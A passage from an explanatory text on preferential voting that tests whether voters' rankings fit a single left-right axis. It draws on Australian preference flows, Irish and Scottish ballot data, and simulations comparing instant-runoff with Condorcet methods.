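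## Australia: transfers with three large parties and the Greens

Voters in Burlington and Alaska were choosing among individuals, so it is hard to tell how much personality caused their rankings to depart from the left-right axis. Australian elections let us test how well the axis fits organized parties, because the same parties run almost everywhere, voters usually have to rank every candidate, and officials publish how each smaller party's supporters ranked the two largest. The usual order from left to right is the Greens, Labor, the Coalition of the Liberal and National parties, and One Nation, a right-wing populist party led by Pauline Hanson.

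For decades, the final count in most seats was between Labor and the Coalition, and forecasters mainly needed to know which of the two each smaller party's voters preferred. In 2026 One Nation outpolled the Liberals at the South Australian state election and Labor at the Victorian one. In many seats the votes being transferred were now Labor's or the Coalition's, and forecasters had little past data on where those votes would go.

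### The official flows

A preference flow is the share of a party's voters who ranked one of two finalists above the other. Australian officials calculate flows for the two-party-preferred figure, which counts every ballot nationwide for either Labor or the Coalition, whichever the voter ranked higher. At the 2025 federal election, Labor received 55.2% of this count and the Coalition 44.8%. First preferences for Labor made up 34.6% of the votes in the count.

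The flows below come from the Australian Electoral Commission's *Two party preferred preference flow* (2025).

| Party | Axis predicts | Ranked Labor higher | Ranked Coalition higher | Skipped the neighbor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greens | All to Labor | 88.2% | 11.8% | 11.8% |
| One Nation | All to the Coalition | 25.5% | 74.5% | 25.5% |
| Independents | Nothing | 67.2% | 32.8% | – |

The Greens and One Nation are at the ends of the axis, and about 476,000 of their 2.88 million voters, or one in six, skipped the neighboring party. The true number of off-axis ballots must be higher, because this test checks only one pair of parties and so misses, for example, the off-axis ballot of a Greens supporter who ranked Labor second and One Nation third.

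Independents have no common place on the axis, so their two-to-one split toward Labor neither supports nor contradicts it.

One Nation fits on a single axis about half as well as the Greens, but some leakage of preferences seems to occur with every party. In seats where the final count included a Liberal but no National, 19% of Nationals voters ranked Labor above the Liberals, their party's coalition partner.

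### Forecasting from the last election

Pollsters can turn first preferences into a two-party figure without placing parties on an axis. They can multiply each smaller party's support by the share of its preferences that flowed to each large party at the previous election, then add the results to the support for Labor and the Coalition. This method handles off-axis ballots as long as voters rank the two large parties much as they did last time.

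Preference flows don't always stay the same between elections. According to Pearls and Irritations' *Election flows reveal nearly 90% of Greens preferenced Labor ahead of Coalition*, One Nation's flow to the Coalition rose by 10.2 percentage points between 2022 and 2025. One Nation had 6.4% of first preferences, so a forecaster using the old flow would have understated the Coalition's two-party figure by about 0.65 points. The Greens' flow to Labor rose by 2.5 points and the independents' by 3.4, which together added about 0.55 points to Labor's two-party figure, so the errors almost cancelled. If One Nation had 20% of the vote, though, a 10-point error in its flow would move the two-party figure by two points.

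A larger problem is that the two-party figure doesn't describe a contest between Labor and One Nation. In posts from May 2026, including *Begging For Debunking*, the election analyst Kevin Bonham (2026) also gives a "shadow" figure for that contest. He had Labor ahead of the Coalition by 52.4 to 47.6 nationally, and ahead of One Nation by 52.9 to 47.1. To calculate the shadow figure, he has to estimate how Coalition voters rank Labor and One Nation, which the 2025 preference flows don't show.

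### Compulsory rankings and how-to-vote cards

Voters must rank every candidate at federal elections but can stop after one at New South Wales state elections, so comparing the two can show the effect of compulsory ranking. The election analyst Antony Green (2026) reports in *NSW2027* that Greens voters in the state favored Labor over the Coalition by 87.3% to 12.7% at the 2025 federal election. At the 2023 state election, 59.5% of Greens votes went to Labor, 7.3% went to the Coalition, and 33.2% were exhausted.

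Among Greens voters who made a choice in 2023, 89% chose Labor, so optional ranking hardly affected the direction of the flow. But Labor gained a net 52 votes for every 100 Greens voters instead of 75, which makes it harder for a trailing Labor candidate to catch up.

Parties try to influence transfers with how-to-vote cards, which are leaflets suggesting a ranking. Volunteers hand them out at polling places. A card is much weaker than the party tickets in Fiji because it has no effect unless the voter copies it. In the Australian Election Study, a long-running academic survey, the share of voters who said they followed a card for the House of Representatives fell from 56% in 1996 to 31% in 2025 (Cameron, McAllister and Pietsch 2025, *Trends in Australian Political Opinion*).

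Even 31% probably overstates the cards' influence on an ordinary Labor–Coalition contest. Bonham points out that major-party supporters are the most likely to follow a card, and their later preferences are not counted in such a contest. The cards could matter more in seats where Labor or the Coalition finishes third.

### Victoria: one in five votes and one seat

Victoria elected its 88-member lower house on November 28, 2026. The Coalition won easily with 35.7% of first preferences, according to The Queenslander's *The real risk facing Victoria’s coalition government* (2026). Ben Raue's *Explaining the shape of the vote* (The Tally Room, 2026) puts One Nation at 20.3%, Labor at 18.2% and the Greens at 14.5%. By December 4, with some counts unfinished, Labor and the Greens had each won more seats than One Nation, which had won only Lara and still had a chance in three others.

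One Nation did best in rural seats where its main opponent was the Coalition. The Coalition is between One Nation and the other parties on the axis, so Labor and Greens voters should all prefer it to One Nation. Antony Green examined 12 of these contests in *Lessons for the NSW Election from Victoria* (2026) and found that about 80% of Labor and Greens voters preferred the Coalition. He lists five seats that the Coalition won from second place, and gives preference flows for three of them. The last two columns below are calculated from his figures.

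| Seat | One Nation first preferences | Coalition first preferences | Flow to Coalition | Flow it needed | Final count, Coalition to One Nation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Morwell | 40.0% | 31.4% | 84.5% | 65.0% | 55.6 to 44.4 |
| Murray Plains | 44.6% | 38.9% | 78.2% | 67.3% | 51.8 to 48.2 |
| Narracan | 38.2% | 36.2% | 78.9% | 53.9% | 56.4 to 43.6 |

The axis gives the right winner in all three, but with too large a margin. If everyone else in Murray Plains had preferred the Nationals to One Nation, the Nationals would have won by 55.4 to 44.6. Some of those who preferred One Nation instead had supported small parties or independents, whose supporters the axis doesn't place.

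One Nation's new state leader, Colleen Harkin, concluded that "we're just going to have to up our primary vote", according to The Queenslander's *‘Ready to govern’* (2026). In Murray Plains, One Nation would have tied if it had taken only another 1.8 points of first preferences from the Nationals.

Truncated ballots could have had the same effect. If 39% of the other voters in Murray Plains had ranked neither finalist, and the rest had split as they did, One Nation would have won. That rate is realistic, since at the 2023 New South Wales election 40% of Labor voters marked only a first preference even where Labor's how-to-vote card recommended a full ranking, and 65% did so where the card recommended a single "1". Antony Green expects optional ranking to cost the Coalition seats when New South Wales votes in March 2027.

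### Lara, Eureka and the fight for third place

Lara, on the outskirts of Geelong, is traditionally a Labor seat (New England Times Engage, *One Nation in Victoria managed a strong primary vote*, 2026). The final contest there was between One Nation and Labor, so the Coalition had already been eliminated. The transfer of Coalition votes matters most in a seat like this, but the order of the parties on the axis doesn't predict which way those votes will go, because the Coalition is between the two remaining parties.

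In a sample of Victorian contests between One Nation and Labor, votes for other candidates split almost evenly between the two, so the leader on first preferences usually stays ahead. One Nation seems to have led from the start in Lara. The Tally Room's *Rise of the third-and-fourth vote* (2026) mentions ten seats where the leading candidate had come from behind. Seven of these candidates were from the Coalition, three were from the Greens, and none were from One Nation.

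If the Coalition had overtaken Labor in Lara, One Nation would have faced a much harder final round. To see why, consider a simplified case in which Labor, the Coalition and One Nation are the last three candidates, with about a third of the votes each, and their votes transfer at roughly the rates seen in South Australia earlier in the year.

| Third place | Before the last transfer | Where its votes go | Final round |
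|---|---|---|---|
| Coalition | One Nation 34, Labor 34, Coalition 32 | 68% to One Nation | One Nation 56, Labor 44 |
| Labor | One Nation 34, Coalition 34, Labor 32 | 71% to the Coalition | Coalition 57, One Nation 43 |
| One Nation | Labor 34, Coalition 34, One Nation 32 | 69% to the Coalition | Coalition 56, Labor 44 |

The Coalition beats either opponent in the final round but can be eliminated before it. A two-point change in one party's support can move the seat from the Coalition to One Nation, which would be a center squeeze.

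Eureka may turn out to be a real case.

1. One Nation began with 30.4% of first preferences and the Liberals with 27.9%. Labor was behind both.
2. As the smaller candidates dropped out, their votes lifted Labor into the top two.
3. Either the Liberal or the One Nation candidate will therefore finish third, and the survivor will beat Labor. This is Raue's reading of the count in The Tally Room's *Did One Nation really not get any preferences?* (2026), published on December 4. (Antony Green had listed the seat as a Liberal win five days earlier.)

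If 80% of the other voters preferred the Liberal to One Nation, as in the rural seats, the Liberal would win that two-way contest by about 61 to 39. Even a 54% flow would be enough to win it. The Liberal would then beat both rivals head to head but lose the seat by finishing third.

Close races for second place used to be unusual in Victoria. From 1976 to 1999, the average gap between second and third on first preferences was more than 25 points. In 2026 it was 7.8 points, and in half the seats it was five points or less, as The Tally Room reports. In Williamstown, the Greens won with 16.8% of first preferences, the lowest winning share in the state's history. In Broadmeadows, a Greens candidate in fourth place with 16.9% still had a plausible route to victory on December 2, because votes from the Victorian Socialists, a small party further left, could lift the Greens into the top three and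 then past Labor.

Despite this, the candidate who led on first preferences was winning in 78 of the 88 seats. Antony Green gives a similar rate for full-ranking elections since 1990, with about nine in ten leaders winning. Raue suspects that the votes available for transfer were fairly evenly divided between left and right, so they often cancelled out.

### Did One Nation get no preferences?

After the election, the Greens' state leader, Ellen Sandell, said that One Nation was not getting any preferences because a "large, large majority of Victorians actually put them last". Raue tested this using two-way counts that officials began on election night. Officials have to guess the two finalists in advance, and in many suburban seats they wrongly guessed Labor and One Nation. These counts couldn't determine the winner, but they recorded how voters ranked Labor against One Nation, which the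 real count would not have shown. They supply some of the missing comparisons that made it so hard to identify a Condorcet winner from Australia's published totals.

One Nation received an average of 50.4% of the other candidates' votes in 14 counts against Labor, but only 19.3% in 15 counts against the Coalition.

If the first figure holds statewide, Sandell's claim can't be right. A voter who puts One Nation last must rank Labor above it. Labor's voters were 18.2% of the electorate, and 61.5% voted for neither Labor nor One Nation. About half of that second group would have ranked Labor above One Nation, which adds about 30.5%. At most 49% of Victorians could therefore have put One Nation last, and the real share would be lower because some of those who ranked Labor above One Nation put another party last. The 14 seats weren't a random sample, but Raue found that the mix of other parties'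 voters in them was close to the statewide mix.

Sandell treats uncounted preferences as if voters hadn't marked them. One Nation seems to have had plenty of support among Coalition voters, but officials don't transfer votes from a Coalition candidate who reaches the final round. One Nation's low seat total was therefore partly a result of its position next to the largest party on the axis. The 19.3% is evidence only that other voters preferred the Coalition to One Nation.

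One Nation would have done better under plurality, because it led on first preferences in all five seats that Antony Green lists as Coalition wins from second place.

### South Australia, March 2026

In South Australia's election, One Nation won 22.9% of first preferences and the Liberals 18.9%, but a popular Labor government took 34 of the 47 seats. The Liberals won five and One Nation four. Labor faced One Nation in the final round in 25 seats and the Liberals in only 13.

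The last transfers tested the single-axis model fairly directly, because all the transferred votes came from one candidate's pile. Antony Green published these averages when about two-thirds of the seats had released full counts.

| Third-placed party | Finalists | Seats | Followed the axis | Went against it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greens | Labor, Liberal | 5 | 85% to Labor | 15% |
| Greens | Labor, One Nation | 10 | 81% to Labor | 19% |
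| One Nation | Labor, Liberal | 6 | 69% to Liberal | 31% |
| Labor | Liberal, One Nation | 1 | 71% to Liberal | 29% |
| Liberal | Labor, One Nation | 7 | Any split does (68% to One Nation) | – |

He warns that each pile includes votes inherited from candidates who dropped out earlier, so these figures are not preference flows. Some of the 31% who moved from One Nation to Labor may have voted first for another candidate. The departures from the axis are a little larger than in the 2025 federal figures, and mixed piles could explain some of the difference.

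In the two Greens rows, 19% of Greens voters preferred One Nation to Labor, while 15% preferred the Liberals to Labor. This is odd if voters judge parties by distance, because One Nation is the party furthest from the Greens. The figures come from different seats, and in one of them the ballot's layout may have contributed. Raue notes in The Tally Room's *How preferences flowed in South Australia* (2026) that almost a third of the Greens pile in Elizabeth went to One Nation. Someone there who voted for the Greens and then numbered straight down the ballot paper would have put One Nation second.

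In the seat of Hammond, the winner depended on a transfer that the one-dimensional model does not determine. One Nation narrowly led Labor on first preferences, with each on about 27%, but transfers from eliminated candidates had put Labor ahead by the time three candidates remained. The Liberal was then eliminated, and One Nation won after receiving 73.5% of the votes the Liberal held. In Enfield, One Nation received only 53% of the votes in the same kind of transfer.

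Preferences changed the leader in only two of the 47 seats. Independents won both, including one in Finniss who came from fourth place.

### Distance, recommendations and dislike of the government

Voters may rank one party above another because it is closer to their views, because they are following a how-to-vote card, or because they want to remove the government. These motives can all produce the same ballot, but some elections help to tell them apart.

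Before South Australia's 2026 election, One Nation (2026) announced that it would recommend a first preference for itself and leave the other boxes to the voter. The ballots in its piles still favored the Liberals over Labor by 69% to 31%, so most of these voters evidently didn't need a how-to-vote card to prefer the party next to theirs on the axis. The result was very close to that of 2025, when 71% of One Nation voters in the state preferred the Coalition, according to the Australian Electoral Commission's *Two Party Preferred Flow of Preferences By State By Party* (2025).

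A by-election in the Queensland seat of Stafford in May 2026 supports the same conclusion. The Greens, unusually, recommended neither large party, but the share of their voters' preferences that went to Labor rose from 83.7% to 86.4%. Bonham suggests that left-wing voters with doubts about Labor had moved to other small parties, so the remaining Greens voters were more pro-Labor.

How-to-vote cards make some difference. At Queensland's 2017 state election, One Nation recommended Labor in some seats and Labor's conservative opponents in others, and Bonham estimates that preference flows differed by 10 to 12 points as a result. The Tally Room's *Could the Greens hurt Labor with their preferences in New South Wales?* (2026) reports that the Greens' flow to Labor in that state was 13 points lower in 2007, and 12.3 points lower in 2015, in seats where the Greens made no recommendation. The Coalition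 gained only slightly in those seats, so most of the missing votes must have been exhausted, which full ranking would have prevented. The Greens may have withheld recommendations where their supporters already disliked Labor, in which case these figures overstate the cards' effect.

Small parties' how-to-vote cards don't always follow the axis either. In South Australia, the Animal Justice Party generally ranked the four main parties in perfect left-to-right order. But Bowe (2026) observed in *South Australian election minus nine days* that Legalise Cannabis seemed to favor a left-wing order in the city and a right-wing one in the country.

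The best evidence that voters were reacting to the government comes from Victorian seats where officials counted Labor against the Greens. On a single axis, every Coalition and One Nation voter should prefer Labor to the Greens, and the Liberals' how-to-vote cards also recommended Labor. But Raue found in The Tally Room's post-election analysis that the Greens received almost two-thirds of the other candidates' votes. Some of these came from Victorian Socialists supporters, who can rank the Greens second in a way that fits the axis. Statewide, however, candidates outside the four main parties had only 11% of first preferences, compared with 56% for the Coalition and One Nation. The Socialists were stronger in some of these seats, but they seem unlikely to have supplied most of the votes that went to the Greens.

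A plausible explanation is that many conservative voters ranked the Greens above Labor to punish an unpopular Labor government seeking a fourth term. The Fiji Labour Party's allies had ranked parties in a similar way in 1999.

In South Australia, where the Labor government was popular, transfers went the other way in Croydon, the one Labor–Greens contest. A clear majority of One Nation's pile there went to Labor over the Greens, according to The Poll Bludger's *South Australian election late counting* (2026). The comparison is imperfect because Croydon is the premier's own seat and just over a fifth of that pile had started as Liberal votes. Some of those Liberal voters may have followed their party's how-to-vote card, which favored Labor.

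Changes of government could also explain some of the federal figures. The Coalition was in power before the 2022 election and Labor before the 2025 one, and One Nation voters moved toward the Coalition in between. But Greens voters moved toward Labor while it was in office, so a general desire to vote out the government can't explain both changes. The totals also don't show how many One Nation voters were reacting to the government and how many to a different how-to-vote card. An earlier reversal of the party's recommendation in Queensland shifted flows by about as much as they moved nationally between 2022 and 2025.

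## Looking for an axis in real ballots

Australian preference flows compare only two parties at a time, and analysts chose the left-to-right order before looking at the flows. Anyone with a file of full ballots can instead try every ordering of the parties, count the ballots that are single-peaked on each, keep the ordering with the highest count, and then work out what it means.

Researchers were slow to look for an axis in real ballots. Sixty years after Black's theorem, Conitzer wrote in *Eliciting Single-Peaked Preferences Using Comparison Queries* (2009) that he knew of no empirical study of how often voters' preferences are single-peaked.

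### A search by hand

Suppose 100 voters rank four parties, P, Q, R and S.

| Voters | Ranking |
|---|---|
| 30 | P-Q-R-S |
| 18 | Q-R-P-S |
| 16 | R-Q-S-P |
| 24 | S-R-Q-P |
| 12 | P-S-Q-R |

Four parties can be ordered in 24 ways, but an axis read backwards is the same axis, so there are 12 possible axes. A ballot that fits an axis must rank one of the two end parties last. S comes last on 48 ballots, P on 40 and R on 12. Since three parties come last on some ballot, no axis fits every ballot, but P and S look like the two ends. With those ends, P-Q-R-S fits 88 ballots and P-R-Q-S fits 34. None of the other ten axes fits more than 60, so P-Q-R-S fits best.

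There are several ways to measure how far these ballots are from a perfect fit. The simplest is the number of ballots to remove, which is 12. The technical literature calls the voters who cast them mavericks. Another measure is the number of swaps between neighboring parties needed to make a ballot fit. P-S-Q-R needs two, first S with Q and then S with R. A third is the number of parties to remove, which is one, because every ballot fits P-Q-R once S is removed. An analyst could also add axes until every ballot fits at least one of them. The 12 ballots that don't fit the first axis fit R-Q-P-S, so two axes are enough.

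Removing ballots is a harsh measure because it treats a voter who mixes up two minor parties at the bottom as not fitting the axis at all, while counting swaps is gentler. There is no standard choice even for simpler ballots. Delemazure, Dong and colleagues (2024), in *Comparing Ways of Obtaining Candidate Orderings from Approval Ballots*, compare five rules for finding an axis when voters only mark the candidates they approve of, and note that earlier work gives little help in choosing among them.

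### How good a fit chance produces

Any given axis allows 8 of the 24 rankings, so random ballots fit it a third of the time. Each complete ballot fits exactly four of the 12 axes, so the average fit across all 12 is always one third, and the best axis fits at least a third of ballots. With 100 random ballots, the best axis would typically fit about 40%. With 10,000, it would fit about 34%, because luck matters less in a large sample. A fit of 88% is therefore well above chance, but random ballots would typically produce a fit of 40% in an electorate of 100.

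Truncated ballots raise the chance level much more. A ballot that names only one party fits all 12 axes, and one that names two fits six, since the two parties only have to be neighbors. *Candidate Moderation under Instant Runoff and Condorcet Voting* (McCune, Jones and colleagues, 2026) bases its simulations of four-candidate races on American elections and has 34% of voters name one candidate and 20% name two. With that mix, a given axis would fit 59% of ballots even if voters chose at random. A study that reports one percentage for all ballots can therefore make an electorate look one-dimensional when many of its voters stopped ranking early. It is better to report complete ballots separately or to compare the result with random ballots of the same lengths.

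Random rankings are also an easy baseline to beat, because real voters often agree about which candidates are strong. If everyone submits P-Q-R-S, every ballot fits four different axes, even if the parties differ only in fame. This seems to happen in practice. *Collecting, Classifying, Analyzing, and Using Real-World Elections* (2022) found 79 exactly single-peaked elections in its data, and in 78 of them every voter had the same first choice.

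### The cost of the search

The number of possible axes grows from 12 for four candidates to 2,520 for seven and about 240 million for twelve. A computer can still check quickly whether some axis fits every ballot. *Single-peaked consistency and its complexity*, by Escoffier, Lang and Öztürk, gives a method that puts last-placed candidates at the ends and works inward. Its running time grows in proportion to the number of ballots times the number of candidates.

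Finding the best axis when none is perfect is much harder. The problem is NP-complete, which means nobody knows a method that is fast in every case. Elkind and colleagues explain that it is easy to find the fewest candidates to remove so that the remaining ballots fit an axis, but hard to find the fewest voters to remove.

Sui, Francois-Nienaber and Boutilier (2013), in *Multi-Dimensional Single-Peaked Consistency and Its Approximations*, made the search practical by also building each axis from the outside in. Once two candidates are placed at the ends, any ballot that ranks someone else last cannot fit the axis. The remaining ballots are the most that any axis with those ends could fit. If that number is no higher than the best score so far, the program skips every axis with those ends. With twelve candidates, it completed only three axes and finished in under three seconds.

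### Two Dublin constituencies

Sui and colleagues applied this method to ballots from two constituencies at Ireland's 2002 general election.

| | Dublin West | Dublin North |
|---|---|---|
| Candidates | 9 | 12 |
| Ballots | 29,989 | 43,942 |
| Complete rankings | 3,800 | 3,662 |
| Complete rankings that fit the best axis | 109 (2.9%) | 14 (0.4%) |
| Expected on any one axis if voters ranked at random | 2.7 | 0.02 |

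Choosing the best-fitting axis would raise the number of random ballots that fit to roughly a dozen in Dublin West and three in Dublin North. More of the real ballots fit than that, so voters did share some structure. But 14 ballots is a tiny number. Every ranking fits some axis, so 14 voters casting the same ranking would have produced that count.

The percentages are so low partly because the test gets harder with more candidates. A nine-candidate ballot, read from the bottom up, has to pass seven checks, and failing any of them rules it out. A final figure of 2.9% means that, on average, about 60% of the remaining ballots passed each check, compared with 35% for random rankings. In Dublin North the averages are 57% and 29%. A three-candidate race has only one check, which is partly why the Alaska and Burlington ballots fitted an axis so much better.

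The ballots don't fit a single axis even by less strict measures. Covering all the complete rankings would take at least 35 axes in Dublin West and 262 in Dublin North, and the quick method that Sui and colleagues used needed 447 and 1,452. They also tried removing candidates from each ballot, with the choice varying by voter. To make every ballot fit one axis, their method had to remove seven of the nine candidates in Dublin West and ten of the twelve in Dublin North, leaving two, and any ranking of two candidates fits any axis.

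When Sui and colleagues included truncated ballots, the best axis fitted 6% of ballots in Dublin West and 6.5% in Dublin North, figures they call preliminary. Complete rankings made up only 13% of all ballots in Dublin West and 8% in Dublin North. People who rank twelve candidates may also not think hard about which to put ninth and which tenth.

Irish constituencies elect several members by the single transferable vote. Voters rank candidates as they do under IRV, so the same test applies, but the results may look worse than in a single-seat contest because parties often run more than one candidate. Suppose two candidates from one party are next to each other on the axis. Voters to their right should prefer the nearer one, but may have no real reason to. If they choose at random, half of them fail the test even if their ranking of the parties fits the axis perfectly. The Dublin figures are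 therefore good evidence against ordering all the candidates on one line, but weaker evidence against ordering the parties that way.

### What a second axis adds

With two axes the fit looks far better. Under Sui and colleagues' definition, a voter has to rank one candidate above another only if the first is between the voter's favorite and the second on both axes. The best pair of axes they found fits 65.7% of complete rankings in Dublin West and 47.3% in Dublin North. If each voter may leave out two candidates in Dublin West or three in Dublin North, the pair fits over 99% of these rankings in both. They conclude that two dimensions explain these ballots very well.

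But two axes rule out surprisingly few rankings, and with four parties they may rule out none. For example, only Q and R are between other parties on the axis P-Q-R-S, and only P and S are on the axis Q-P-S-R. No party is between two others on both axes, so all 24 rankings fit. Straight-line distance in a plane is more restrictive, allowing at most 18.

Random rankings of nine candidates also fit two axes fairly often. The candidates can be split into a group of five and a group of four, with the five on the left of one axis and on the right of the other, and the order within each group the same on both. A ballot then only has to respect the order within the group containing the voter's favorite, and 22% of all possible rankings do so. For twelve candidates in two groups of six, 4% do. Removing candidates raises these percentages steeply.

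| Candidates crossed off | Dublin West ballots | Random rankings of 9 | Dublin North ballots | Random rankings of 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 65.7% | 22% | 47.3% | 4% |
| Up to one | 93.5% | 77% | 80.5% | 35% |
| Up to two | 99.7% | 99.1% | 93.8% | 84% |
| Up to three | 100% | 100% | 99.5% | 99.7% |

The random columns use the pair of axes just described, and the best pair would fit random ballots at least as well. The fits above 99% are no evidence for two dimensions, because random ballots would score about the same. The top row is much better evidence. A second axis captures something real about these voters, especially in Dublin North, but leaves a third to a half of complete rankings unexplained.

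### Scottish and American ballots

In *Metric geometry for ranking-based voting*, Duchin and Tapp (2026) studied 1,070 Scottish local elections held between 2007 and 2022, almost all for three or four seats. They measured how similar candidates are to one another instead of fitting an axis. Two candidates count as close if voters tend to rank them in nearby positions. Duchin and Tapp used this measure to split the candidates in each election into two groups without looking at party labels.

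The groups almost always kept candidates of the same party together. In 855 elections, at least one of the five main parties had more than one candidate. One version of the method separated candidates of the same party in only eight of these elections, and another in only three. Across parties, the Scottish National Party (SNP) and the Greens were consistently the closest pair. Both support Scottish independence, so the grouping may partly reflect that issue.

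Duchin and Tapp's detailed example, Pentland Hills in Edinburgh in 2017, suggests that independence isn't the whole explanation. When they divided the seven candidates into two groups, one contained the two Conservatives and the other contained everyone else. If independence had been the main divide, Labour and the Liberal Democrats should have been grouped with the Conservatives, who also oppose it. When the voters are divided into three groups, the ballots form a triangle of SNP, Labour and Conservative supporters, which is hard to fit on a single line.

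These voters ranked 3.2 candidates on average. The most common ballot, cast by 1,342 of the 11,315 voters, listed only the two Conservatives, in alphabetical order. It fits any axis with the Conservatives side by side, but it contains no information about the order of the other parties.

*Can ranked-choice voting elect the least popular candidate?* provides an indirect test for larger collections. With three candidates and complete ballots on one axis, nobody ranks the middle candidate last, so the candidate with the most last places is ranked last by more than half of the voters. That candidate would lose every two-way contest and can't win under IRV. So if the IRV winner has the most last places, the ballots can't all fit one axis. The researchers reduced each election to its last three candidates. For ballots that named only one candidate, they assigned second choices in the same proportions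 as among that candidate's other supporters.

| Elections | Number | Winner had the most last places |
|---|---|---|
| American | 401 | 11 (2.7%) |
| Australian | 325 | 19 (5.8%) |
| Scottish | 1,128 | 101 (9.0%) |
| Scottish, one candidate kept per party | 1,128 | 38 (3.4%) |

This test is a poor measure of how well an axis fits, because an election can pass with many off-axis ballots or fail with very few. For example, an election with last-place shares of 49%, 48% and 3% fails if the candidate with 49% wins, even though the best axis fits 97% of ballots. The last two rows are more informative. Keeping one candidate per party removes most of the Scottish failures, which supports the suspicion that multi-seat ballots look less one-dimensional partly because parties run several candidates.

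### Naming the axis

A search can find an order of candidates, but not what that order represents. Sui and colleagues don't say what their Dublin axes represent. In Alaska and Burlington, the best order matched the usual left-to-right one, but there are only three possible axes for three candidates, so a match is not very surprising. In Scotland, an order running from the Greens through the SNP, Labour and the Liberal Democrats to the Conservatives could represent a scale from left to right, or from support for independence to support for the union.

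An analyst can choose between explanations by ordering the candidates in other ways, such as by ideology, ethnicity, fame or home town from north to south, and counting how many of the same ballots fit each order. If the home-town order fits nearly as many ballots as the best axis and the ideological order fits far fewer, locality is the better explanation. Where two orders are nearly the same, as they might be in Scotland, the analyst can't tell from the ballots which explanation is better.

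The shape of the space is also uncertain. *Drawing a Map of Elections* (2025) describes rankings that are single-peaked on a circle, where a voter's top choices form an unbroken stretch of a ring. If we join the ends of P-Q-R-S, P and S become neighbors, and the 12 P-S-Q-R ballots that didn't fit the line now fit the ring, as do the other 88. A ring is plausible where the two extremes help each other against the middle, as the radical parties might in the Fiji model. But a ring allows 16 of the 24 possible rankings, so a perfect fit to it is less impressive than a perfect fit to a line.

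A forecast based on the axis can also be wrong even when the axis fits most ballots. In the IRV count of these ballots, R is eliminated first and its 16 votes go to Q. S is eliminated next, and Q beats P by 58 to 42. The 12 off-axis ballots stay with P throughout, so their lower rankings have no effect. Suppose instead that those 12 voters rank the parties P-Q-R-S, which fits the axis, but nine of R's supporters switch to R-P-Q-S, which doesn't. The fit rises from 88% to 91%. An analyst who relied on the axis and knew that all of R's supporters prefer Q to S would predict a win for Q. But when R is eliminated, those nine votes go to P, which wins with 51.

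## Simulated electorates: changing the dimensions and the ballots

A simulation can show whether the winner would change if a second issue divided the voters, or if more of them stopped ranking early. The analyst makes up an electorate, counts the votes, changes one assumption and counts again. Real ballots can't show this because they only record how voters ranked the candidates who ran.

### Every American state on one line

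In *Beyond the Spoiler Effect* (2024), Atkinson, Foley and Ganz simulated IRV elections in every American state. They took voters from the Cooperative Election Study, a survey of more than 50,000 Americans, and placed them on a line from −0.5 to 0.5. The line has five equal sections: strong Democrats, other Democrats, people who lean toward neither party, other Republicans and strong Republicans. They ran 100,000 elections per state. In each election, four voters picked at random became the candidates, and everyone ranked all four by distance.

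The simulation compared IRV with a Condorcet method, which elects the Condorcet winner whenever there is one. When voters and candidates lie on a line and every voter ranks every candidate, the Condorcet winner is the candidate closest to the median voter. No other rule can elect a candidate closer to the median, so the simulation measures how far IRV falls short. According to Foley's summary on Election Law Blog, Condorcet winners were closer to the median than IRV winners in all states, and the difference was much larger in polarized states.

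McCune and colleagues repeated the exercise with a slightly different polarized electorate and got similar results. On a line of length 1, the IRV winner was an average of 0.142 from the median voter across all the states, and the Condorcet winner was 0.101 away. In Michigan the distances were 0.189 and 0.134, and in Vermont only 0.067 and 0.059.

### Voters who stop ranking

McCune and colleagues then tested whether this gap persists under more realistic behavior. They used a different survey question, because a strong Democrat isn't necessarily far to the left, and some people on the far left don't feel close to the party. Their seven groups run from "very liberal" to "very conservative". In one version of each state, people who call themselves "middle of the road" stay in the middle, so the voters form three clusters. In the other, most of them move toward the party they identify with,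 which leaves two clusters.

Starting from complete and accurate rankings, they made these changes:

- **Truncation by distance.** Voters leave out any candidate more than 0.26 away, or 0.37 in a three-candidate race. McCune and colleagues chose these limits so that about a third of voters name only one candidate, as in American elections.
- **Random truncation.** About as many voters name only one candidate, but their positions have nothing to do with it.
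- **Abstention.** People vote only if some candidate is within 0.14 of them.
- **Misperception.** Each voter sees each candidate up to 0.14 away from the candidate's true position. Some ballots therefore no longer fit the axis.

The table gives the average distance from the median voter in four-candidate elections with two clusters of voters.

| Voter behavior | Condorcet winner | IRV winner | How much further the IRV winner is |
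|---|---|---|---|
| Complete, accurate rankings | 0.101 | 0.142 | 41% |
| Truncation by distance | 0.144 | 0.148 | 3% |
| Random truncation | 0.129 | 0.152 | 18% |
| Abstention | 0.140 | 0.182 | 30% |
| Misperception | 0.101 | 0.141 | 40% |
| Distance truncation, abstention and misperception | 0.173 | 0.183 | 6% |

Truncation by distance by itself removes nearly all of the gap between the Condorcet method and IRV, because it makes the Condorcet method worse and leaves IRV winners about where they were.

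To see why, suppose Left is at −0.35, Center at 0 and Right at 0.35. There are 41 voters at −0.4, 39 at 0.4, and 20 very close to 0, who all rank Center first and split evenly on their second choice. With complete ballots, Center beats Left 59 to 41 and Right 61 to 39. But the outer voters are 0.4 from Center, beyond the three-candidate limit of 0.37, so under truncation they rank only their favorite. Left then beats Center 41 to 20 and Right 51 to 49, which makes Left the Condorcet winner on the truncated ballots.

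IRV elects Left in both cases. Center drops out first, so IRV would never have counted the second preferences that the outer voters left blank. Right's supporters still prefer Center to Left, but a Condorcet method can use that preference only if they record it.

How much the gap shrinks also depends on the number of candidates. With three candidates and two clusters, the Condorcet and IRV winners start only 0.020 apart in average distance. Truncation by distance reduces the gap to 0.013, and all three changes together reduce it to 0.017.

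IRV and the Condorcet method can also elect different candidates even when their winners' average distances are similar. In Michigan, with four candidates, three clusters and all three changes, the two methods disagreed in about 35% of elections. IRV elected more candidates who were somewhat liberal or in the middle, and the Condorcet method elected more who were somewhat conservative.

### Random errors and shared ones

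Misperception changed roughly 55% of the ballots in four-candidate races but hardly moved the average winner. A voter who mistakes a centrist for a conservative is balanced by another who makes the opposite mistake. (Many of the changed ballots still fit the axis, so 55% isn't the share of off-axis ballots.)

This supports forecasts based on an axis only if voters depart from it independently. In Fiji, a party ticket moved nearly all of a party's votes off the axis in the same direction. Victorian conservatives who ranked the Greens above Labor also seem to have shared a reason. The simulated errors don't test cases like these, because voters in the one-dimensional model can misjudge where candidates are on the line but can't care about anything else. McCune and colleagues acknowledge that real preferences may not be even approximately single-peaked.

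They also consider how voters would behave if a Condorcet method were in use. People might rank more candidates, which would bring back the original gap. Or candidates squeezed by a popular centrist might ask their supporters to rank nobody else. Palin asked for this in Alaska, even under IRV, and only 36% of her voters complied.

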